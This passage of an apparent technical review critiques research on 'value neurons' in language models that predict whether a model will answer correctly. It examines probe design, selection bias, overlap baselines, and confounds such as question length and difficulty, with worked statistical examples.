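The choice of method matters most when k is small. In the example with A, A′ and B, ranking A′ above B lowers AUC by 0.06 at k = 2 but has no effect at k = 3. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference of means when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of k, and exact search when a researcher needs a guarantee.

They also found that the number of units needed depends heavily on the property. For compound words such as "social security", the probe's error on new text fell steadily as k rose and then stopped falling at a visible kink. They suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature, which would be a less arbitrary cut-off than 1%. For distinguishing true from false completions of factual statements, probes on a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024,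 where it reached 90% in the best layer. In the largest model they studied, that is 6% of a layer's MLP neurons. Falsehood is closer to correctness than most of the other properties they tested, so this is some evidence against expecting a very sparse signal. But the models had not written these statements, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe detected confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

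### Separating the ranking from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), criticise the common practice of using one probe both to rank neurons and to test the ranking. The resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe, so a strong or weak probe may hide how good the selected units are. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing every ranking with every probe. Gurnee and colleagues point out that exact search also helps, because a provably best set leaves no ranking error to confuse with probe error.

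This criticism applies to one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, which changes the probe as well as the neurons it reads. Over four models and two benchmarks, their value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67, against 0.60 for the latent correctness direction (LCD), which uses the full hidden state. But the value neurons were read by a two-layer network trained with a TD loss, while LCD is a linear probe. A fairer test of the selection would compare the same two-layer probe before and after pruning. Xu and colleagues' pruning curves are nearly flat, so the unpruned probe probably had much the same advantage over LCD, which suggests that the advantage comes from the probe rather than the selection.

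### Why weights alone can misrank coordinates

The effect of a coordinate on a linear probe's output depends on its weight and on how much its activation varies. If coordinate j has standard deviation sⱼ, its contribution varies by

|wⱼ| sⱼ

Ranking coordinates by weight alone can put them in the wrong order. A coordinate with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 40 contributes 2.

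Ranking coordinates by probe weight can wrongly favour those with small values or those with large ones. Suppose two coordinates carry different information and matter equally, but one has values 100 times as large. A well-fitted probe will give the large one a weight 100 times smaller, so the ranking will tend to discard it. If the two are copies of one signal, their weights depend on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent starting from zero weights changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the large coordinate gets a weight 100 times greater. Adam, which rescales each weight's updates separately, tends to move both by similar amounts. Xu and colleagues use AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it is hard to know in advance which coordinates will rank highest.

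A two-layer probe has a further ambiguity. Multiplying all the input weights of an intermediate unit by 2, along with its constant, and halving its output weight leaves every prediction unchanged, because ReLU simply passes the factor through. But it doubles that unit's share of nⱼ. Suppose one intermediate unit has a weight of 3 on coordinate 1, and another has a weight of 2 on coordinate 2. Coordinate 1 ranks first. After the change to the second unit, coordinate 2 has a weight of 4 and ranks first, although the probe computes exactly the same function. Including the output weights wₖ and the standard deviation gives a score without this problem:

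sⱼ Σₖ |wₖ| |Wₖⱼ|

Standardising the inputs before training the probe solves the problem of unequal scale. The researcher subtracts each coordinate's average over the training questions and divides by its standard deviation, so a weight on the new input already equals wⱼsⱼ. Xu and colleagues also train a "dopamine probe" to predict TD errors, named after the brain cells thought to signal such errors in animals. They describe standardising its inputs, using each coordinate's average and standard deviation over the tokens of a response, but they describe feeding the hidden state itself into the value probe. The dopamine procedure couldn't work for value at the end of the question, because there are no response tokens yet, but standardising across questions could.

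Misranking does not undermine the pruning result. If the ranking had discarded coordinates the probe relied on heavily, the AUC should have fallen, and it did not. Misranking does affect which coordinates are selected, and a different, equally reasonable score might have selected others.

### How outlier coordinates could enter a selected set

Scale matters because the coordinates of a transformer's hidden states vary by very different amounts. Sun and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), found that a very few activations can be many thousands of times larger than typical ones. These activations appear at particular coordinates, often at the first token of a text, and keep nearly the same value whatever the text is about. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), found that one to three "rogue dimensions" can dominate standard measures of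 similarity between hidden states. Standardising the coordinates reduces the problem.

A coordinate that is always 1,000 contains no information about whether an answer will be correct, but it can still receive a large weight. Changing its weight by only 0.001 shifts the probe's sum by 1, so during training it can act as a second constant term whose weight keeps moving. An outlier coordinate can also be mildly informative. For instance, if its value differs by a small percentage for long questions, the absolute difference may be large and easy for a probe to pick up.

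Xu and colleagues list overlap between value neurons and large-activation coordinates among their unresolved confounds. But they found that zeroing value neurons harmed the model more than zeroing outlier coordinates chosen by four published criteria, which suggests that the sets differ. Counting the shared coordinates directly would be more informative, as would plotting each selected coordinate's typical size.

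### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

Selecting from thousands of candidates will find apparent signals in pure noise. Suppose all 3,584 coordinates are independent noise, and the model answers 75 of a researcher's 100 questions correctly. A coordinate's AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of the 3,584 will have an AUC of about 0.75 by luck, if the researcher accepts either high or low activation as a sign of success. A probe that adds up the best 36, each with the appropriate sign, will separate correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly on these questions, but both the probe and the best single coordinate will perform at chance on new ones.

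Circular analysis, or "double dipping," is the mistake of using the same data to select units and to measure how well those units do. *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) drew attention to it in brain imaging, where researchers often pick the most responsive of many thousands of small regions.

Xu and colleagues' main curves largely avoid selection bias, because they train and rank on 80% of the questions and calculate AUC on the other 20%. For the comparison with LCD, however, they report the AUC of value neurons "at the optimal pruning ratio", and their settings list 15 ratios. If they chose the best ratio on the same questions that provided the final AUC, the result is somewhat too high. The bias is probably modest, because probes that share most of their useful inputs make similar errors. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.05 and the correlation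 between estimates were 0.9, taking the best of 15 would add about 0.03, which is less than half of the 0.07 lead over LCD.

A similar issue affects the dopamine probe, which Xu and colleagues train and test only on steps with large TD errors. They compared four thresholds for "large" and adopted 0.3. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured TD errors was 0.152 for a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 for 0.2, 0.281 for 0.3 and 0.193 for 0.4. The advantage of 0.3 over 0.2 is small and may be partly luck. The threshold also limits the result to steps that change the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points.

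Researchers can prevent this bias with *nested splits*. They rank coordinates on one part of the data, choose the layer and the number of coordinates on another, and use a third part only once, to compute the final AUC. With only 500 questions, the third part would be small, so they would need to repeat the process over several splits and average the results.

*Shuffling the labels* checks the complete procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the correct and incorrect labels among the questions, then repeats every step, including the ranking and the choice of pruning ratio. If the procedure is sound, the AUCs from many runs will centre on 0.5, and their spread shows how high an AUC can get by chance. Shuffling only after selecting the coordinates would miss the bias that selection introduces.

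Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure is based on *control tasks*, which, unlike shuffled labels, give each word a random label that it keeps in the test data. An equivalent test for value might give each mathematical topic a fixed random label. If 36 coordinates predicted these labels as well as they predict success, sparsity would be a general property of the probe and the hidden state rather than something specific to reward.

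Gurnee and colleagues used another control that goes through the same selection as the real units. For each compound word, they took the 100 MLP neurons with the largest differences of means, trained a one-neuron probe on each, and recorded the accuracy of the best 50 on held-out text. They then multiplied all the activations by a random matrix and repeated the selection on the resulting mixtures. Individual neurons were more predictive than the mixtures. Since both had the same opportunity to score well by luck, this is credible evidence that individual MLP neurons are meaningful for these words.

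### How far the selected sets overlap

Xu and colleagues measure repeatability by intersection over union (IoU), the number of coordinates two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 36 coordinates that share 16 contain 56 different coordinates, so their IoU is 16/56, or about 0.29. Two sets of 36 chosen uniformly at random share 0.36 coordinates on average, which gives an IoU of about 0.005.

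The table shows the IoU, averaged over layers 2 to 4, for value probes trained on MATH500. The probes cover three related models: the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and two versions that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero.

| Pruning ratio | Coordinates kept | Chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
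| 0.50 | 1,792 | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 0.80 | 717 | 0.111 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.454 |
| 0.90 | 358 | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 0.96 | 143 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.316 | 0.266 |
| 0.98 | 72 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| 0.99 | 36 | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

At a pruning ratio of 0.99, the base model and SimpleRL-Zoo share about 16 of 36 coordinates, more than 40 times the number expected from uniform random selection. The two versions with further training share about 14. These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning created the selected coordinates from nothing. But more than half of a model's value neurons lose that label after further training.

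Xu and colleagues also compared sets from different datasets within one model. In layer 3 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the IoU for each pair among GSM8K, MATH500 and the science benchmark ARC was above chance at every pruning ratio and rose sharply as the ratio approached 1. The highest-ranked coordinates are therefore the most consistent across tasks. Many of the curves for layers 2 and 4 had the same shape. The IoU in the table does not rise this way, so the highest-ranked coordinates seem more consistent across tasks than across models.

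A high IoU doesn't show that a coordinate has the same role in both sets. The L1 norm ignores signs, so a coordinate could be high before correct answers on one dataset and low before them on another. Applying a trained probe to new data tests the signs as well. When Xu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a value probe trained on MATH500 had an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, so at least some of what it learned carries over between two kinds of mathematics problem.

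The evidence of overlap is weaker for "dopamine neurons", the coordinates that Xu and colleagues select with the dopamine probe. They took the top 50 in each layer, once on MATH500 and once on a second mathematics dataset, and describe the overlap as significant without giving a number. They note that coordinate 1517 in layer 5 appears in both sets, but this alone is weak evidence, because about 20 coordinates across all layers of one of these models would appear in both by chance.

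The comparison between models works only because all three come from one base model, so coordinate 7 starts out with the same meaning in each. Separately trained models have no such correspondence, and an IoU between their coordinates would be meaningless. For such models, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes a method that identifies important neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with those of neurons in other networks. Applied to value, this method could test whether separately trained models develop similar coordinates.

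### Whether uniform chance is the right baseline

The chance figure of 0.005 assumes that, if value played no role, every coordinate would be equally likely to be selected. If coordinates that are large or otherwise unusual tend to rank higher, two sets will overlap for reasons unrelated to value. Two probes that each choose 36 coordinates at random from the same pool of 81 will share 16 on average (36²/81). A pool of 81 unusual coordinates, about 2% of the layer, would be enough to produce the overlap between the base model and SimpleRL-Zoo. In the much smaller model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined, 2% to 5% of a layer's coordinates had extreme values.

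Counting the coordinates that appear in all three models' sets could distinguish this possibility from a stable core of value coordinates. If two sets share 16 coordinates because those 16 always rank highest, nearly all of the 14 that SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero share should also be in the base model's set. If each set were instead a random choice from a pool of 81, all three would have only about 7 in common.

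Xu and colleagues have good evidence that their ranking does not simply favour certain coordinates. They trained another probe on next-token prediction, with the same architecture and pruning procedure, and compared its top 1% of coordinates with the value neurons. The overlap was 0.7%, or roughly half a coordinate out of 36, against 0.5% by chance. If the ranking always drew from one pool of 81 large coordinates, the two sets would have shared about 16.

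The same result eases a concern about random seeds. A probe's weights start at random values, and Xu and colleagues list a single seed, 0, for training. If this seed gave every probe the same starting weights, coordinates that happened to start with large weights could rank highly in several models. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, would do little to prevent this, because at their settings, with 400 training questions, it would reduce an unused weight by only about 1%. But the same starting weights would also favor those coordinates in the next-token probe, which selects an almost entirely different set.

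This reply depends on how well the next-token probe worked. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurately it predicted the next token, or whether it selected the same coordinates on different datasets. If it learned little, its ranking would be mostly noise and would overlap with any other set at about the chance rate. Another problem is that the next token changes at every step, whereas the TD loss penalises a value estimate for changing from one token to the next. The value probe could therefore favour coordinates that stay steady throughout a response, whatever they represent, and the next-token probe could favour those that fluctuate. A probe for another steady property, such as the topic of the question, would be a stricter control.

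Training value probes on shuffled labels would provide a better baseline than uniform chance. If two models' shuffled-label sets have an IoU near 0.005, the reported overlap reflects value or something correlated with it. If the IoU is near 0.28, the reported overlap reflects the ranking procedure. Comparing the selected coordinates with random ones of similar size would be a simpler alternative.

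### Repeating the selection in one model

The IoU between selections from two models reflects both real differences between the models and the unreliability of the selection. To separate these, we can repeat the selection on the same model with fresh training data and measure the IoU between the two results. If this is 0.9, reinforcement learning has probably moved the value signal to other coordinates. If it is 0.3, two selections from the same model agree no better than selections from related models, and one run is not enough to identify a particular coordinate as a value neuron.

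Xu and colleagues leave open whether selection would find the same neurons across different rollouts (newly sampled responses to the same questions), and they list this as a confound for future work. The error bands on their AUC curves do not measure this stability, because they come from resampling the validation questions while keeping the probe fixed. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

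The selection is likely to be somewhat unstable because each training label comes from a single sampled response. For a question with value v, the label will differ between two rollouts with probability 2v(1 − v), which is 50% when v is 0.5 and 18% when v is 0.9. If a quarter of the 400 training questions had a value of 0.5 and the rest had values of 0 or 1, a new set of responses would change about 50 labels. Sampling several responses to each question and training on the share that were correct would reduce this noise.

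Some selection methods directly favor units with stable contributions. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores MLP neurons and attention outputs by how strongly each contributes to its block's output on texts from a given domain, such as mathematics. It ranks each unit by a cautious lower estimate of its average contribution. With 100 observations, a unit that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2 scores about 0.17, while one that averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.26 and ranks higher. *RACE* can also remove units that rank highly on a reference set of other texts, which excludes units that are active on almost everything. A similar filter for value would exclude coordinates that probes for unrelated properties also select.

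A selection method could pick the same wrong units every time. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* gives an example using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models' activations together to find features specific to one of them. It compares Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The features specific to one model reappeared with new random seeds, but removing them had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of matching size. The researchers then compared the base model with itself, using different halves of the data for the two sides. Although there was no fine-tuning to detect, this comparison produced 50 to 200 times as many "specific" features, which were about as stable across seeds. The method was responding consistently to differences between the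 two sets of text.

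## Whether the readout measures expected reward or question difficulty

Before the model has generated anything, expected reward and difficulty are nearly the same quantity. A question's value is the model's chance of answering it correctly, and the question is difficult for that model if this chance is low. Zhu and colleagues use a two-layer probe and TD loss close to those of Xu and colleagues, and they treat the same estimate as a measure of difficulty as the model perceives it. A readout of difficulty for one particular model could therefore reasonably be called a readout of value.

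The name would also be misleading if the readout reflected only the length, topic or format of the text, which can make a question hard for almost any model. It would be misleading too if the readout stayed the same however well or badly the response went, because it would then be a fixed rating of the question rather than an expectation that changes with progress.

### How length can stand in for value

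Suppose a model answers 90% of short questions correctly and 60% of long ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. If every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, a probe that detects only whether a question is short will score the correct answer higher in 48% of pairs and tie in 44%, for an AUC of 0.70. Value neurons achieve about the same AUC on MATH500.

The problem affects dense and sparse readouts equally, because both learn from the same labels. A dense probe can use length wherever the hidden state represents it. If a few coordinates represent length well, a pruned probe can keep only those, and its pruning curve will be flat.

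Topic can have the same effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes benchmarks that mix easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. On such a benchmark, a probe for correctness may only detect that a question mentions a recent year. The remedy is to add questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong. The paper also compares each probe with a logistic regression on the prompt's year, domain, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over this baseline as evidence of information internal to the model.

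### Whether TD training prevents this

Xu and colleagues argue that a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question, whereas TD training enforces consistency from step to step by tying each estimate to the next. But a probe that relies on fixed features can also be consistent in this way. If it gives the same score throughout a response, every TD error except the last is essentially zero.

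Suppose a question has a value of 0.5 and its outcome depends entirely on the first paragraph, after which the true value is either 1 or 0. With γ = 1, three possible probes have the following sums of squared TD errors.

| Probe | Estimate after the question | Estimate after paragraph 1 | Sum of squared TD errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |
| True value | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0.5² + 0² = 0.25 |
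| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 |

As Xu and colleagues write it, the loss is no lower for the true value than for a fixed question score, and it is lower for a blurred version of the value than for either. Many reinforcement learning programs avoid this problem by treating the later estimate in each TD error as a fixed target. A probe trained that way would learn the true values in this example if its inputs showed how the first paragraph had gone.

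Neither version can help much at the end of the question, where Xu and colleagues calculate their main AUCs. No response exists yet, so the hidden state reflects only the question and the model's processing of it. TD training might still steer the probe towards coordinates that also track progress later in the response, because the same weights have to work at every token. Training the same network on final reward alone and comparing the two probes' AUCs and selected coordinates could test this.

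### The comparison with question length

Xu and colleagues compared value neurons with LCD, the linear probe on the full hidden state, and with three other ways to predict success before the model responds. For stated confidence, they asked it to rate its chance of success from 0 to 1 without solving the problem. Token confidence is the log-probability of the most likely first token. The table gives the AUCs.

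| Model | Dataset | Value neurons | LCD | Question length | Stated confidence | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MATH500 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH500 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
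| Phi-3.5-mini | ARC | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | ARC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | ARC | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Question length, a single number that requires no access to the model, is the second-best predictor on average. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it beats value neurons on both datasets. Value neurons beat length by an average of 0.03 on MATH500 and 0.07 on ARC, so the evidence that they measure something other than length comes mostly from ARC's science questions.

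Some of the baselines are weaker than they need to be. Phi-3.5-mini's stated confidence has an AUC of 0.29 on ARC, so the model was more often right when it reported less confidence. Reversing the score would give 0.71, higher than the 0.63 for value neurons. Knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples, but the value probe uses them too.

The value neurons' lead over LCD can't be attributed to sparsity alone, because the two methods also use different kinds of probe. The choice of layers may matter too. Xu and colleagues average the value neurons' AUC over layers 2 to 4. If they computed LCD at the same layers, they tested it where it is probably weak, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer was usually in the second half of the model.

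Comparing the same two-layer network before and after pruning supports the claim that a few coordinates are enough, but gives no reason to think that selecting them improves prediction.

### How much 100 questions can show

The Hanley-McNeil formula approximates the standard error of an AUC of A from n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

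Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers both score above one incorrect answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the probability that one correct answer scores above two incorrect ones.

MATH500 leaves 100 validation questions. If a model answers 75 correctly and the AUC is 0.70, then Q₁ = 0.538 and Q₂ = 0.576. The three terms in the numerator are 0.21, 3.59 and 2.08, and dividing their sum by 75 × 25 = 1,875 gives a variance of 0.0031. The standard error is its square root, about 0.056, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.81. The small number of incorrect answers limits the precision. With 93 correct and 7 incorrect, the standard error would be 0.089.

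Testing two methods on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their AUCs, because the methods make some of the same errors. If the AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.056. Llama-3.1-8B's lead of 0.06 over question length on MATH500 is then about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The average lead of 0.05 across all eight rows is more reliable, but how much more depends on how independent the rows are. If all eight were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.020. But the four models answered the same questions, and if the eight rows contain only as much information as two independent ones, the standard error is 0.040. The lead is therefore between 1.3 and 2.5 standard errors. If choosing the best pruning ratio added 0.03, as roughly estimated earlier, only 0.02 of the lead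 remains.

### Transfer from MATH500 to GSM8K

A probe that has learned quirks of one dataset should do worse on another. Xu and colleagues trained the value probe for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.692, the same as on MATH500 to two decimal places. On GSM8K, the AUC was lower for question length (0.661), LCD (0.641), stated confidence (0.640) and token confidence (0.570).

This transfer suggests that the probe does not rely on quirks of MATH500, but it could still rely only on length, which predicts success on both datasets. The lead of 0.031 is also small. Llama answers about 91% of GSM8K problems correctly, so even the full test set of 1,319 problems would contain only about 120 errors, and the difference would have a standard error of about 0.02 under the same assumptions as before.

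Transfer is more informative when a text-only predictor fails on the new data, as happened when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues moved from trivia to other factual questions. They also found that models that sometimes answer "I don't know" did so more often on questions with low scores. Both results suggest that the direction reflects something about the model's knowledge and not just the question's wording. But the direction failed on GSM8K, so these results offer little support for a value signal in mathematics.

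### Holding the question's features constant

A direct way to exclude length and topic is to compare only matched questions. In the example with short and long questions, a probe that detects only length has an AUC of 0.5 within either group. But matching can discard most of the data. The MATH benchmark has seven subjects and five difficulty levels, so matching on both would leave about 54 of the 1,875 correct-incorrect pairs if the questions were spread evenly.

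One test that uses all the data is to add the probe to a predictor that already includes these features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* runs this test on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that solves logic puzzles. A probe on the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUC of 0.683. A baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needs, had an AUC of 0.681. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The probe may have added information, but the test can't establish that it did because the interval includes zero.

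Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested early signals on MATH problems with two small models and fixed the analysis before looking at the test results. A baseline using difficulty level, topic, surface features of the text and which model was answering had an AUC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, some from hidden states, raised the AUC to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, which is compatible with no gain or a substantial one. The test set had only 17 problems, and the fifteen measurements are much cruder than a trained probe.

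A different control replaces the model's hidden states with those of another model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B as they processed a question to predict, for example, whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer it correctly. These probes did as well as probes on the model's own states in mathematics, and about as well in factual recall for two of the three models.

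One model's hidden states could predict another model's correctness because models tend to fail on the same questions. The models in the study agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal about Qwen's own chances of answering correctly would also predict Llama's. The researchers also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in factual recall, but still none in mathematics. The factual advantage emerged gradually from the early-to-middle layers onward.

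I think this is the most serious evidence against the view that the value neurons carry information specific to one model. Xu and colleagues work mainly with mathematics problems, and their comparisons with other methods use layers 2 to 4. Ashuach and colleagues' results give the least reason to expect model-specific information in that subject and those layers. One could easily repeat Ashuach and colleagues' test with value neurons by training a probe on 36 coordinates of another model's hidden state and seeing whether it predicts success equally well.

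### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question, as in best-of-N sampling, removes the influence of its length, topic and difficulty. Bulut shows why ordinary AUCs reveal little about how a particular attempt is going. If λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

AUC = λ · AUC_within + (1 − λ) · AUC_between

A score that depends only on the question is the same for every answer to that question, so all within-question pairs tie and AUC_within is exactly 0.5. Xu and colleagues' experiments have one answer per question and therefore no within-question pairs, so λ is zero and the AUC doesn't depend on within-question ranking.

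Even with several answers per question, λ is usually small. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that same-question pairs made up less than 1% of all pairs in its experiments. One measure of token certainty, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, ranked 80.1% of different-question pairs correctly but only 58.3% of same-question pairs. The overall AUC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

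Other predictors of correctness show the same gap. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that AUC falls sharply when measured within questions, across models and benchmarks. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.849 over all answers and 0.496 within problems. The within-problem AUC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested.

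Bulut also predicted whether each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers was correct from the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were correct. This predictor had an AUC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that he cites for published probes. The comparison weakens claims that a probe detects the correctness of a particular attempt, because the predictor had no information about that attempt. The predictor is closer to a target for a readout at the end of the question, since the share of correct answers is itself an estimate of the value at that point.

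*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports the main positive result for a probe applied early in the reasoning. On 73 pairs of answers to the same logic puzzles, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, but a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text did as well, at 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly when the incorrect answer reached a conclusion first and 52% otherwise, so it may be detecting how soon an answer reaches a conclusion. On GSM8K it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.

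There is more to detect later in a response, as SWIFT's success in choosing among finished answers showed. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues also compare responses to the same question. At each paragraph break, the model generates four possible continuations, and the dopamine probe picks one. Average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. With a probe trained on MATH500, accuracy on GSM8K was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice.

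Question difficulty can't explain these gains, since all the candidates continue the same response. However, for two of the three models on MATH500, choosing a candidate at random beat greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, by nearly 8 points. Random choice uses no score, so the way the text is generated can produce differences of this size. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B is easier to interpret, because random choice (46.3%) and greedy decoding (47.3%) were about equal and the probe reached 54.6%.

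### Whether the estimate changes as the response develops

A stricter test would be whether value neurons track the probability of success as it rises and falls within a response. Xu and colleagues report the neurons' AUC at the start and end of the response. It was about 0.7 after the question on MATH500, and mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the response for four models on Minerva Math, another mathematics dataset. The higher AUC at the end is consistent with an estimate that improves as the response develops, although the datasets differ.

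A finished response also offers more shortcuts, because unusual length or the lack of a clear final answer can predict failure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where the model generates its own answer. The AUC of 0.8 therefore needs a baseline computed from the response text, just as the earlier AUCs needed one computed from question length.

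Question-level confounds affect TD errors less. If an estimate is the sum of a fixed question score and a part that changes with progress, subtracting one step's estimate from the next removes the fixed score. Standardising the dopamine probe's inputs within each response also removes any constant difference between easy and hard questions. The average rank correlation of 0.28 between predicted and measured TD errors is modest, but it is harder to explain by length or topic than an AUC of 0.7.

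Question difficulty could still affect the results because only TD errors larger than 0.3 in magnitude are included. If the value before a step is 0.2, it can't fall by more than 0.2, so any error that large must be positive. If the value is 0.8, any error that large must be negative, because the value can't rise by more than 0.2. A probe that detected only whether success was likely before the step could therefore predict the sign of many errors. Comparing only steps with similar starting values would remove this possibility.

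The same data could be used to test the value neurons directly. Xu and colleagues already estimate the probability of success at each paragraph break by sampling completions. They could subtract each response's starting estimate from its later ones, do the same for the value neurons' output, and check whether the two sets of changes correlate. A score that depended only on the question would stay constant throughout a response, so it would not correlate with the changes in estimated success.

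### Actual success and the model's own judgement

A readout could change in the right way during a response and still track what the model judges to be correct instead of what is correct. The two usually agree, so most experiments can't separate them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked at cases where they clearly disagree, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed higher than right answers that it rejected.

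This would count against value neurons as Xu and colleagues define them, because they define value as the actual probability of a correct answer. It would fit the term's origin in neuroscience better, since an animal's value neurons reflect the reward it expects, which may differ from the reward it gets. Lu's test requires finished answers for the model to judge, so it applies to the readout at the end of the response. The closest equivalent before the response is to select questions on which the model is confidently wrong and check whether the value neurons predict success or failure.
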